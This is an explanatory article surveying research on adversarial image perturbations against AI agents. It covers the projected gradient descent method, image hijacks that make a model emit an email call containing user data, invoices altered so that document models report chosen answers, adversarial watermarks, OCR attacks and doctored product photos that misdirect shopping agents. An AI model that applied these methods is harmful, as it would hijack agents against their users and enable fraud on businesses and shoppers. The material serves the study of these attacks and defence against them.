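# Adversarial perturbations against AI agents that read documents and images

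## How small changes to an image mislead an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as clicking a button or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Many agents work from images, such as desktop screenshots, scanned invoices, product photos, or frames from a robot's camera. They usually interpret these images with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

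An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, usually small, computed to make the model produce a wrong or attacker-chosen output. Researchers have studied these perturbations since at least 2013, at first mostly on programs that classify inputs, where the direct result was a wrong label. When a model's output controls an agent's actions, the same weakness can lead the agent to make a payment or purchase, or to leak an email.

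### From screenshot to action

When an agent operates a desktop computer, software captures the screen as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue brightness value between 0 and 255. In some agents, a screen parser processes this capture first. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser for Windows agents that draws numbered boxes around the buttons, text and pictures it finds, and adds a written list of what each box holds and where it sits. Systems that process documents often run text recognition at the same stage, but some go straight from the page image to an answer, including the two document models attacked in *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025).

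The picture then usually shrinks. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a 1920×1080 screenshot becomes 1456×819, and an A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 becomes 924×1307. Padding then brings each side up to a multiple of 28 pixels. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so it alters fine patterns before they reach the model.

A vision encoder turns the remaining pixels into lists of numbers. The language model receives these along with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a record of earlier steps and the parser's list, if there is one. It produces text, typically some reasoning about the screen, a plan and the next action. The last component, the action parser, turns that text into clicks, keystrokes or commands, but only if the text is in a fixed format. In one such format, described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the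 model emits structured calls with names like "type" and "screenshot", and the application runs each call and returns a result or a new image. If the application shrank the screenshot, it has to scale the click coordinates back up, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* explains. The loop then repeats with a new screenshot.

An outsider can usually alter only one part of this chain, the content that appears in the capture. They can post a picture, buy an advertisement, offer a wallpaper for download or send an invoice without access to the victim's machine. The attack also enters before most conventional protections apply. Pintore and colleagues note that encryption and integrity checks only guarantee that nobody altered a document after upload, which doesn't help if the document was already hostile when uploaded.

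The attacker can't control any step after the capture, so the pattern has to still work once the image is shrunk. In Aichberger and colleagues' set-up, it also has to leave the parser's boxes where they were, because a changed box would change the rest of the model's input. If the attacker wants an action, the model's text has to be in a form that the action parser accepts.

### The perturbation, the budget and the patch

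Write x for the clean image, δ for the perturbation, q for the text that accompanies the image, f for the model and y* for the output the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\,q),\;y^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } i.$$

L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing y*. For text, it is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each word or word fragment of y*, given those before it. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to write exactly what the attacker chose.

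The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most that any pixel value may change, written as a fraction of the brightness range. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is only a rough proxy for what a person would not notice, since the visibility of a change depends on the picture around it. The changed image, x + δ, must also be valid, with whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255.

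An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image, such as a logo, a stamp or a posted picture, so δ is zero everywhere else. Attackers often use a larger budget inside a patch, because a strange-looking stamp on an invoice arouses less suspicion than changes that make the whole invoice look strange.

An adversarial perturbation contains no text that a person could read, even under magnification. An attacker can also hide actual words in an image, for example in very faint type, and the model then reads them. Both methods can be used for prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats content it reads as an instruction. An attacker can hide words without doing calculations on the model's parameters, and the words can work on any model that reads well enough. A perturbation instead exploits the numerical details of particular models, and searching the image for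 suspicious wording will not detect it.

### Why the direction matters more than the size

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes two lines of research that arrived at these attacks separately. One began in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a handwritten 3 step by step until a classifier labelled it a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. They also tested malware detectors that count keywords in the structure of PDF files. Removing anything from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding is easy, and five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

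The other line of research began with deep networks for image recognition. Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for the eye to detect could make such a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Networks with a different architecture or different training data often misclassified the same altered picture.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that small changes to an image can mislead deep networks because the networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

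Suppose a scorer takes in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies every input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker may change each input by 8/255. The best use of that budget is to raise every input whose weight is positive and lower every input whose weight is negative. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way, and the total is

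$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47.$$

Now keep every change at the same size and choose its sign by tossing a coin. Most of the changes cancel each other out. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.12.$$

The two altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the aligned change moves the score almost 400 times as far as the random one typically does. This is why a model can tolerate camera noise and still fail against a perturbation no larger than that noise. The gap widens with resolution because the aligned shift grows with the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. At the same budget, a patch covering a seventh of the picture would shift the score by just under 7, and raising the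 budget inside the patch makes up for the lost area.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a real linear model of this kind, one that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits with aligned changes. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, though people can still read such digits easily. They also trained a deep network on images with random noise of the same size. It still got 86% to 90% of the aligned examples wrong, about the same as a network trained without noise.

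Deep networks are not linear, so the linear example doesn't fully explain them. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations and cites experiments that are hard to reconcile with the linear one: some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples, and the examples that affect deep networks should look different from those that affect linear classifiers. Many small aligned changes can still add up in a deep network, because close to any given picture it behaves roughly like a linear scorer whose weights are the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues used that approximation to build an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. Changing pixel values by the smallest step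 in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave their demonstration picture.

### Projected gradient descent

The trouble with a single large step is that the gradient holds only near the point where the attacker computed it. As the picture changes, so do the "weights". The remedy is to take small steps and recompute, which is what projected gradient descent does. Biggio and colleagues had already used a procedure of this type, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. Against a model that produces text, it runs like this:

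1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point inside the budget.
2. Feed the image and the accompanying text to the model and compute the loss on the target output. The calculation supplies the first part of the target at each position and checks how probable the model makes the next word.
3. Work backwards through the model to obtain the gradient for every pixel value. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.
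4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The common version uses only the sign of the gradient, so all values move equally far.
5. Project, which means pulling every value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. For a patch, this also undoes any change outside the region.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model reliably produces the target, or until the attacker gives up.

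In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each round computes

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

If a pixel value starts at 120 under a budget of 8/255, and the gradient keeps pushing it upwards in steps of 2, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128, the highest value the budget allows. Later rounds mostly change the values whose gradient changes sign as the rest of the image changes.

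A search like this could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues looked for that problem by restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The end points lay far apart from one another, but the loss they reached was nearly the same every time. From this Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is a conjecture, and they based it on small classifiers of digits and of tiny photographs, but it helps explain why later work, including the work on agents, keeps returning to the same method. (Their own aim was defensive: they wanted strong attacks in order to train networks on them.)

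Step 3 is harder with an agent because the gradient has to pass from the output text back through the language model, the encoder and the resizing to the original pixels, and some of those components don't allow it. Pintore and colleagues rebuilt the image preparation of both their target models in a form that passes gradients, computed the perturbation, saved the page as an ordinary image, and tested it on fresh, unmodified copies of the models. Aichberger and colleagues could not compute gradients through the screen parser, so they ran it first, chose a region where it drew no boxes, and checked at intervals during the computation that it still drew none there.

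### What the attacker has to know

Steps 2 and 3 require the model's parameters. An attack computed with full access to them is called a white-box attack. If the victim uses an open model that anyone can download, the attacker only has to find out which model it is. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have access to the parameters and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs.

An attacker without access to the target model usually relies on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a different, available model (a surrogate) and hoping it also works on the target. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker train a surrogate detector on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as the target had been trained on. Evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the target.

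That result somewhat overstates how well attacks transfer, since the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and did the same narrow task. The gap between white-box and transfer attacks was larger for the image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack. Their network for small photographs kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. How well an attack transfers depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, and an attacker may want an agent to do quite a lot.

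### From wrong labels to tool calls

The mildest outcome is a wrong description of a picture, which causes harm only if the agent acts on it, say by buying the wrong product. The second, more specific outcome is a false answer to a particular question, such as an invoice total that differs from the one on the page. Pintore and colleagues studied this case with automated payment in mind, but they measured the answers themselves, and no agent in their experiments paid anything. The third outcome is an attacker-chosen command, where the model outputs text that the action parser will execute. The attacker then doesn't need the agent to draw a harmful conclusion from bad information.

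In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) extended these attacks from a model's descriptions to its commands. They imagined a personal assistant that has access to private data and looks at images from untrusted sources. A parser turns the assistant's text output into actions, so whoever controls that text also controls the actions. They tested LLaVA, an open vision-language model that joins an existing vision encoder to the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. LLaVA was strong for an open model in 2023 but is far behind the models that agents use now.

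Bailey and colleagues used projected gradient descent with one addition. An attacker who posts an image can't know what the user will ask, so the researchers minimised the loss summed over 52,000 instructions from a public dataset, so that a single image would produce the target behaviour whatever the request. They then tested the image on 1,000 requests they hadn't used to compute it.

One target was a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website. Another was a correctly formed call to an email function, addressed to the attacker, with the user's own input copied into the message. The second is harder because the model has to reproduce a template exactly and also fill it with text that changes every time. The third target in the table below was a false belief: the researchers wanted the model to answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Computing the image from a set of example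 answers would have helped very little, since most answers don't depend on where the Eiffel Tower is. Instead, the researchers gave the model a written instruction containing the false claim, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and computed an image that reproduced those probabilities without the instruction.

| Budget | Fixed sentence | Email call with the user's data | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
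|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

The percentages are attack success rates, the share of trials in which the attack reached its goal. Success meant an exact match for the sentence, a valid call containing the user's text for the email, and an answer consistent with Rome for the Eiffel Tower, judged by hand on 20 questions. The rates rise sharply between 2/255 and 4/255, but those in the last column are low. Making the model treat a false claim as true, even when answering new questions, took far larger changes to the image than making it recite a sentence. With no limit on the size of the change, the rate reached 85%, and the model named the Tiber as the river beside the tower.

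The difference between reciting and acting was even clearer with patches. A patch of 60 × 60 pixels in a fixed position, about 7% of the image, produced the fixed sentence in 95% of trials and the email call in 4%. At 100 × 100 pixels, the email call rose to 92%. A patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half the image to produce the sentence reliably, and at that size it never produced the email call. The distinction between perturbation and hidden text was also less clear for these moving patches, because recognisable shapes, including bits of text and objects, emerged in them during the computation.

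These experiments did not send any emails. The assistant was hypothetical, and an attack succeeded if the model wrote the right text. If the model had been connected to an action parser of the kind Bailey and colleagues describe, that text would have been enough to send an email.

The attack did not transfer between models. Images computed on LLaVA to produce the fixed sentence never produced it on BLIP-2, and images computed on BLIP-2 also failed on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues then computed one image against two models at once. It succeeded on those models at rates of 99.8% and 80.6% but still scored 0% on BLIP-2, although the loss there fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. They took this drop as a hint that images computed against more models might eventually transfer. Other groups had by then transferred perturbations to models they couldn't inspect, but Bailey and colleagues point out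 that those perturbations changed what the model took the picture to show, which is a much less specific goal than making it produce an exact command.

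## Invoices altered so that a document model reads false answers

A company that receives many invoices can have a model read each uploaded file, answer a fixed question, such as what the total is, and pass the answer to the software that books or pays the bill. Pintore and colleagues designed their attack for this arrangement, with payment protocols for AI agents in mind. The attacker supplies the invoice and so controls every pixel of the file. The attacker also knows the question, because it is fixed, and has a full copy of the model, including its parameters and the steps that prepare images for it. The attacker wants the page to look normal to a person but make the model give an answer the attacker chose.

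### Carrying the gradient back to the page

Pintore and colleagues attacked two models, Pix2Struct and Donut, that answer questions directly from an image of the page. Both models alter the saved image before reading it. Pix2Struct prints the question as a header above the page, rescales the image without distorting it and cuts it into small squares. Donut receives the question as text and fits the page onto a fixed-size canvas, padding any gaps. Both then normalise the pixel values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Donut uses fixed values from ImageNet, a large photo collection, while Pix2Struct calculates them from each image. A change in one corner of an invoice therefore slightly shifts the numbers that Pix2Struct receives for the rest of the page.

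The attacker has to backpropagate the gradient through the image preparation steps to the original image. A perturbation computed on the prepared image can't be converted back exactly, because resizing discards information.

That is mathematically easy. When a page shrinks, each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones, and each old pixel receives a share of the gradient in proportion to its weight. If a new pixel takes a quarter of its value from each of four old ones, a gradient of 0.8 on the new pixel becomes 0.2 on each of the four. Normalisation is only a subtraction and a division. The hard part was rebuilding each model's preparation steps, as the first section described. Pintore and colleagues also kept the perturbation out of Pix2Struct's question header, which the attacker can't change, and rounded the pixels to whole numbers after every step so that saving the file would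 not change the result.

### A loss that ignores finished tokens

The model produces its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and writes the highest-scoring one. Pintore and colleagues attacked Pix2Struct using the ordinary loss, the sum of negative logarithms described earlier. That loss could stop improving before the model gave the answer they wanted, so they designed a different loss for Donut.

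The new loss looks at the gap between the highest score at a position and the score of the token that the attacker wants there. For a target of T tokens it is the average gap,

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_t^{\text{top}}-z_t^{*}\right),$$

where the first score belongs to the model's current first choice and the second to the target token. The gap is zero wherever the two are the same token. Suppose the target has three tokens. The first trails the model's choice by 1.3, the second already is the model's choice, and the third trails by 0.5. Then

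$$L=\frac{1.3+0+0.5}{3}=0.6,$$

and the next step works only on the first and third tokens.

Minimizing the ordinary loss would still put effort into raising the second token's probability. At 60%, that token would add −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, to the total, and its contribution would reach zero only at 100%. The attacker doesn't need that certainty, because the model writes the target exactly once every target token ranks first, however narrow the lead. But a narrow lead may not survive if another program compresses or rescales the file before the model gets it.

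### Forcing one answer, then several

Pintore and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 documents from PFL-DocVQA, a public collection of real invoices with questions and answers. Each document was a single image with exactly five questions. An attack on a question counted as successful if the model's answer exactly matched the target answer.

| | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page, one chosen answer | nearly 100% (budget 8/255) | just under 80% (budget 32/255) |
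| Corner patch, one chosen answer | nearly 100% (budget 96/255) | under 20% (budget 96/255) |

The attacks in these tests aimed to produce stock replies such as "No Answer", "Unclear" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any text, including a false amount. They are probably right, since a stock reply is as unrelated to the printed page as a false amount would be. But the model would have to reproduce every digit of the chosen amount, and the success rates in the table don't cover amounts.

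The budgets also differ in how visible the changes are. White paper has pixel values of 255, which a budget of 8/255 can lower only to 247. A budget of 32/255 can lower them to 223, and a careful reader might notice a tint or speckle on the page. A budget of 96/255 can lower them to 159, a mid grey, so the patch is plainly visible and the attacker has to disguise it as a stamp or a logo.

The patch was a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. On an A4 page that is about 1.6% of the area. Under the linear approximation from the first section, the push an attacker can exert is proportional to the area times the budget. Pix2Struct's patch had 12 times the budget of its whole-page attack, so it could exert about a fifth of the push. Donut's patch had only three times the whole-page budget, which gives about a twentieth. Neither model is linear, so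 this is a rough guide, but it is consistent with the patch working much better on Pix2Struct than on Donut.

Forcing several answers at once was much harder. Pintore and colleagues counted an attack on two or more questions as a success only if every answer matched its target. On Pix2Struct, the success rate fell gradually as they added questions, but on Donut it was close to zero with just two. The strict scoring doesn't explain Donut's result, because if each answer had independently matched its target in just under 80% of cases, both would have matched in about 60%. One possible reason, which Pintore and colleagues did not test, is where the question enters the model. Pix2Struct's encoder processes the question along with the page, so its output can change with the question. Donut's encoder produces the same output whatever the question, so a single altered set of features has to lead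 to two unrelated answers.

The answers that the attacker did not target mostly stayed the same. Both models get many answers wrong on clean invoices, so this is best taken to mean that the attack made the other answers little worse, not that they were right. This helps with fraud because, if only the total changes, the supplier's name and the date still match the company's records.

Pintore and colleagues also tried a cruder attack, which they call "denial of answer". It pushes the model away from the correct answer without choosing a replacement, and it needed only a single gradient step. Altering only the patch worked about as well as altering the whole page. The success rate was high for one question and fell as the attack had to spoil more answers at once, though on Donut it fell less steeply than in the targeted attack. This rate overstates the perturbation's effect because it includes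 answers that the model would have got wrong anyway and counts an answer as wrong if a single character is wrong. Pintore and colleagues had hoped that averaging over several questions would also spoil the answers to other questions, but it did not, so an attacker using this method has to know what the system will ask.

### Stronger readers, unknown questions

Pix2Struct (282 million parameters) and Donut (176 million) are small models, and neither reads invoices well. On clean pages they scored 51% and 41% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, which is too low to rely on for paying bills. Pintore and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge, which they describe as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. They left multi-page documents and transfer to other models for future work.

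In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) attacked more accurate models without using the question. Their main targets were Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, open vision-language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These models are no longer the newest, but they answered 87% and 85% of questions exactly right on unaltered pages from DocVQA, a standard test on scanned documents. The attacker again needs the model's parameters, but only for the part that processes the image.

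Han and colleagues hid the perturbation inside a watermark. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly and diagonally across each page, in strokes that covered about 8% of it, and changed only the pixels within those strokes. Their loss compares the vector that the vision encoder produces for each small area of the clean page with the vector for the same area of the watermarked page, and contains no target answer. The attack adjusts the strokes until the similarity between the vectors falls to 0, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

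A plain average of these similarities has a weakness, because it can look low while one region remains almost intact. Suppose one part of the page has a similarity of 0.1 and another 0.7. The average is 0.4, and the attack lowers it just as well by working on the part that it has already ruined. Han and colleagues used a smooth version of the maximum instead, which for these two parts gives

$$\frac{1}{10}\,\ln\frac{e^{10\times 0.1}+e^{10\times 0.7}}{2}\approx 0.63.$$

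Almost all the effort then goes into the part that still resembles the clean page. The change raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL and by 2 on InternVL2.5.

| Watermark on the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 9% |
| With random noise in the strokes | 5% | 8% |
| With the adversarial perturbation | 97% | 72% |

These are the shares of questions that the model answered correctly on the clean page and then got wrong, evaded or left unanswered. The noise in the middle row was about as strong as the perturbation and was in the same strokes, so neither the covering of text nor the size of the changes explains the last row. Tests of robustness to ordinary damage will therefore miss this weakness. For instance, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared 18 models on documents with controlled visual degradation. This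 comparison is useful for judging how models handle bad scans, but not how they handle an attacker.

Han and colleagues added a watermark to 200 pages, placing its strokes mostly in the blank areas. It still spoiled 99% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers, compared with 22% of InternVL2.5's. They suggest the models differ because Qwen2.5-VL combines information across the whole page, while InternVL2.5 cuts the page into tiles and adds a thumbnail, but they did not isolate the cause.

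Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable on about 98% of the attacked pages, almost the same share as for pages with an ordinary watermark. They did not rate whether the attack's watermark looked odd, which an accounts clerk might notice.

Han and colleagues' attack spoils answers whatever the question, but the attacker can't choose the false answer. In one of the published examples, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" where the page has 26,761, and even a crude limit on amounts would stop an error like that. Pintore and colleagues did choose the answer, but they knew the question in advance and attacked models that were much weaker at reading documents. Neither experiment forced a chosen total on a model that reads well. That would probably work for an attacker with access to the model's parameters, given how reliably Bailey and colleagues got LLaVA to produce a fixed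 sentence.

The attack is much weaker when the attacker does not know the exact system. When Han and colleagues shrank their attacked pages so that the longer side was at most 1,280 pixels, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 98% to 17%. An ordinary watermark at that size already had a 9% success rate. Computing the perturbation for several sizes at once raised the attack's rate to 33%. InternVL2.5 was less sensitive to resizing. Its rate fell from 72% to 49%, or to 64% when the perturbation was computed for several sizes. An upload portal that shrinks files before the model receives them would therefore disrupt some attacks by accident, but it is not a reliable defense.

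The attack transferred better between closely related models. Pages altered to fool the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 spoiled 50% of answers from the 2-billion-parameter version, compared with 12% for ordinary watermarks. When pages were transferred between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, in either direction, they spoiled 11% to 12% of answers, only 3 to 6 points more than ordinary watermarks did.

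### Pipelines with separate text recognition

Many document systems transcribe the page with text recognition (OCR), then use another program to interpret it. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still described models that rely on separate OCR as the dominant family. An attacker can target more than one stage of these systems.

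Han and colleagues demonstrated this on MinerU2.5, a model that converts pages to structured text. It first locates the blocks of text, tables and formulas on the page, and then reads each block. The adversarial watermark raised the error in the extracted text from 0.06 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy. To find which stage had failed, they gave the model a mix of clean and attacked inputs on 200 of the pages. The error was only 0.07 when it read the attacked pixels using the clean page's layout, but 0.84 when it read clean pixels using the attacked page's layout. The reading stage could still read the attacked text, but it did not receive the right blocks, and on 37 of the 200 pages it received none. Damage to the layout stage was expected, because Han and colleagues had computed the perturbation against it.

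Attacks on the reading stage are older. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program that splits a page into lines and recognises each line with a neural network, whose parameters they knew. They took 120 words that look similar to their opposites, such as "ascend" and "descend", printed them in 16 fonts and altered the images. In most fonts, Tesseract read more than 90% of the altered words as the opposite. They also altered an image of a whole email so that Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, the length of a visit as 50 minutes instead of 5, and the sender's name as Jerry instead of Terry, while the page still showed the original text.

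These errors also caused mistakes in the program that used the extracted text. Song and Shmatikov chose film reviews that a classifier had judged correctly but would misjudge if certain words were swapped. When the classifier received the text that Tesseract read from altered images of those reviews, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on one collection and to 0% on another.

Attacking the transcript has a clear advantage over attacking Pix2Struct and Donut because the misreading happens before anyone asks a question. A wrong total in the transcript is wrong for every later question, so the attacker doesn't need to know what those questions will be. But the false text has to resemble the printed text, so the attacker can change "hire" to "fire" but hardly to "No Answer". The company can also check a transcript against a second reading, while a model that goes straight from page to answer gives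 it only the answer to check.

Song and Shmatikov found that their attack was fragile outside the conditions they had computed it for. Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the words around it, so they couldn't reuse an altered word by pasting it into another document. The images had no effect on an older version of Tesseract or on OCRopus, a similar program that turns every pixel black or white before reading, which erases almost all of the perturbation. One altered word still worked after printing and scanning, but it needed changes about five times as large as those in the digital version, and Tesseract rejects images that are too noisy.

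However, turning pages black and white is not enough on its own to prevent attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) describes attacks on purely black-and-white images. Flipping a single pixel made Tesseract misread around half of 100 printed four-letter words as other English words, though it had read all 100 correctly before the change. Converting a page to black and white stops attacks that rely on small changes in brightness, but an attacker can move the edges of the letters instead.

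Newer recognition models read a full page, and the surrounding text may help them withstand perturbations. *AIRRI* (2026), a project to make pages readable to people but not to machines, tested GOT-OCR, a vision-language model that transcribes whole documents. On isolated lines with a perturbation budget of 8/255, GOT-OCR got 19% to 20% of the characters wrong, compared with roughly 4% to 6% for the conventional programs Tesseract and EasyOCR. On full pages its error stayed near zero, apparently because context made up for the local damage. GOT-OCR was trained on pages, so some of its errors on isolated lines may come from the format rather than the perturbation. Context also helps less with a digit in an invoice total, which could be almost anything, than with a missing word in a sentence.

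The attackers in most of these experiments had the model's parameters. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the attacker sees only the text the recognition model returns, not its scores or gradients. An outsider who can upload files to a commercial document service and see the results is in roughly this position. The paper names contracts, invoices and identity documents as targets, and treats making the model output a chosen text as strictly harder than causing errors.

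Before reading incoming files, a system may sort them by type, for example to separate invoices from letters. Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, tested attacks and defences on two such classifiers because most earlier research had dealt with natural photographs. *Position-Aware Stamp-Like Adversarial Attack for Document Classification* (2025) confined the perturbation to a stamp, which would not look out of place on a business document. In tests on RVL-CDIP, a common test set of scanned documents, the stamp's position mattered more than its colour, size or shape, so the attack computed its pattern and position together. Pintore and colleagues had fixed their patch in one corner, so a better-placed patch might be more effective than their results on Donut suggest.

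## A product photo that misdirects a shopping agent

A seller on a shopping site controls less of what the model reads than a supplier who sends an invoice, because the seller can change only their own listing. The site decides where that listing appears and which rival products surround it. Mo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *A Trembling House of Cards?*, imagined a malicious seller who alters product images so that a shopping agent prefers an inferior or overpriced item. Later that year, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on working agents in a preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*. They published an extended version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*.

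The preprint's main results are for agents built on GPT-4V, while the published version mostly analyses agents built on GPT-4o, so the two report different success rates. Newer models have since replaced both, along with the other two that Wu and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, so the rates describe agents from 2024 and shouldn't be read as estimates for today's.

### One picture on a crowded page

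The attacker in these experiments can alter one picture and change each of its pixel values by at most 16/256 of the brightness range. The picture takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels, and 70% of the test pages held more than ten pictures. Wu and colleagues did not allow the image attacks to change the listing's text because shoppers are more likely to notice text changes.

The attacker also can't choose a particular click as the target output. To add a product to the basket, the agent has to give the number of the right button, which depends on what else is on the page. An image computed to produce "click button 30" would stop working once the site moved the listing. Wu and colleagues therefore defined two goals for the attacker that leave the agent to work out the clicks. In "illusioning", the agent gets a fact about the page wrong, such as a product's colour, capacity or price. In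 "goal misdirection", it pursues a different task from the one the user gave it, such as leaving a favourable comment.

They built their 200 test tasks on VisualWebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. Each task combines a user's request, one picture to perturb, a goal for the attacker and a program that checks whether the agent achieved that goal, for instance by inspecting the shopping basket. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

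Two design choices raise that rate. Each task starts on the page that contains the altered picture, so the agent always sees it. Wu and colleagues also kept only requests that their best agent could complete without an attack. According to the preprint, that agent completed 17% of the full benchmark, and on most of the other requests it would have been hard to tell a successful attack from an ordinary failure. The rates therefore measure how often the attack works once a competent agent has reached the seller's page, not how often a seller would profit.

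### A caption that the agent trusts

Shopping pages contain many small pictures, which agents in 2024 read poorly from a screenshot. Developers often added a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in a sentence. The main model then received the screenshot, with every button and picture numbered, and a list of the text or caption for each number. Captioners were usually open models, such as the LLaVA model Wu and colleagues used, because sending every picture to a large commercial model is slow and expensive.

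The first white-box attack uses projected gradient descent and the ordinary loss on a target text to make the captioner write a sentence of the attacker's choice. Controlling only 5% of the page is not a problem here, because the captioner receives each picture separately and the perturbation covers the whole picture. In the published tests, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text.

Suppose a user asks for the planter with the most plants. The seller's photo shows one planter, but the perturbation makes the captioner report five. The main model compares the listings, finds that this one has the most, and adds it to the basket. Its reasoning is sound except that it relies on a false caption. A filter that searches for instructions would miss the attack because the caption contains no command, and the agent is still doing what the user asked. The seller must guess what buyers will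 ask for, since a false count of plants won't help if the user wants the blue planter.

Attacking the captioner also avoids a difficulty that Bailey and colleagues met with the Eiffel Tower, where a false belief was much harder to induce than a fixed sentence. Here the perturbation only has to make the captioner output a fixed sentence, which gives the main model the false claim as ordinary text.

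The attack reached its goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o as the main model and in 67% with GPT-4V, the highest rate in the published version. An attacker who could write text directly into the page succeeded against GPT-4o in 40% of tasks. So an attacker who knows the captioner's parameters and controls only a picture has most of the power of one who controls the text. The preprint reported the two types of goal separately. Against GPT-4V, the success rate was 75% for false beliefs and just over 57% for changed tasks. For false beliefs, the rate was 56% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58% against Claude 3 Opus.

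### From open encoders to a closed model

If the agent has no open captioner, the attacker has to deceive a commercial model whose parameters are secret. Wu and colleagues did this by first attacking CLIP models. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting caption produce vectors that point in similar directions. Many vision-language models use an image encoder from CLIP or a similar model. Nobody outside the companies knew whether the closed models did, so Wu and colleagues attacked four open CLIP models at once, hoping that an image that fooled all four would transfer to the commercial model's encoder.

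The attacker writes two short descriptions, a false one, y⁺ ("a white cellphone"), and a true one, y⁻ ("a black cellphone"). With E for the image encoder and T for the text encoder of each CLIP model i, the attack looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),T_i(y^{+})\big)-\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),T_i(y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

within the budget. The cosine measures how similar two vectors are, on the same scale as in Han and colleagues' watermark attack. Say that for one of the models the clean photo scores 0.20 with the false description and 0.30 with the true one. That model contributes −0.10 to the sum. If the perturbation brings the two scores to 0.34 and 0.22, it contributes +0.12, and the photo now fits the lie better than the truth.

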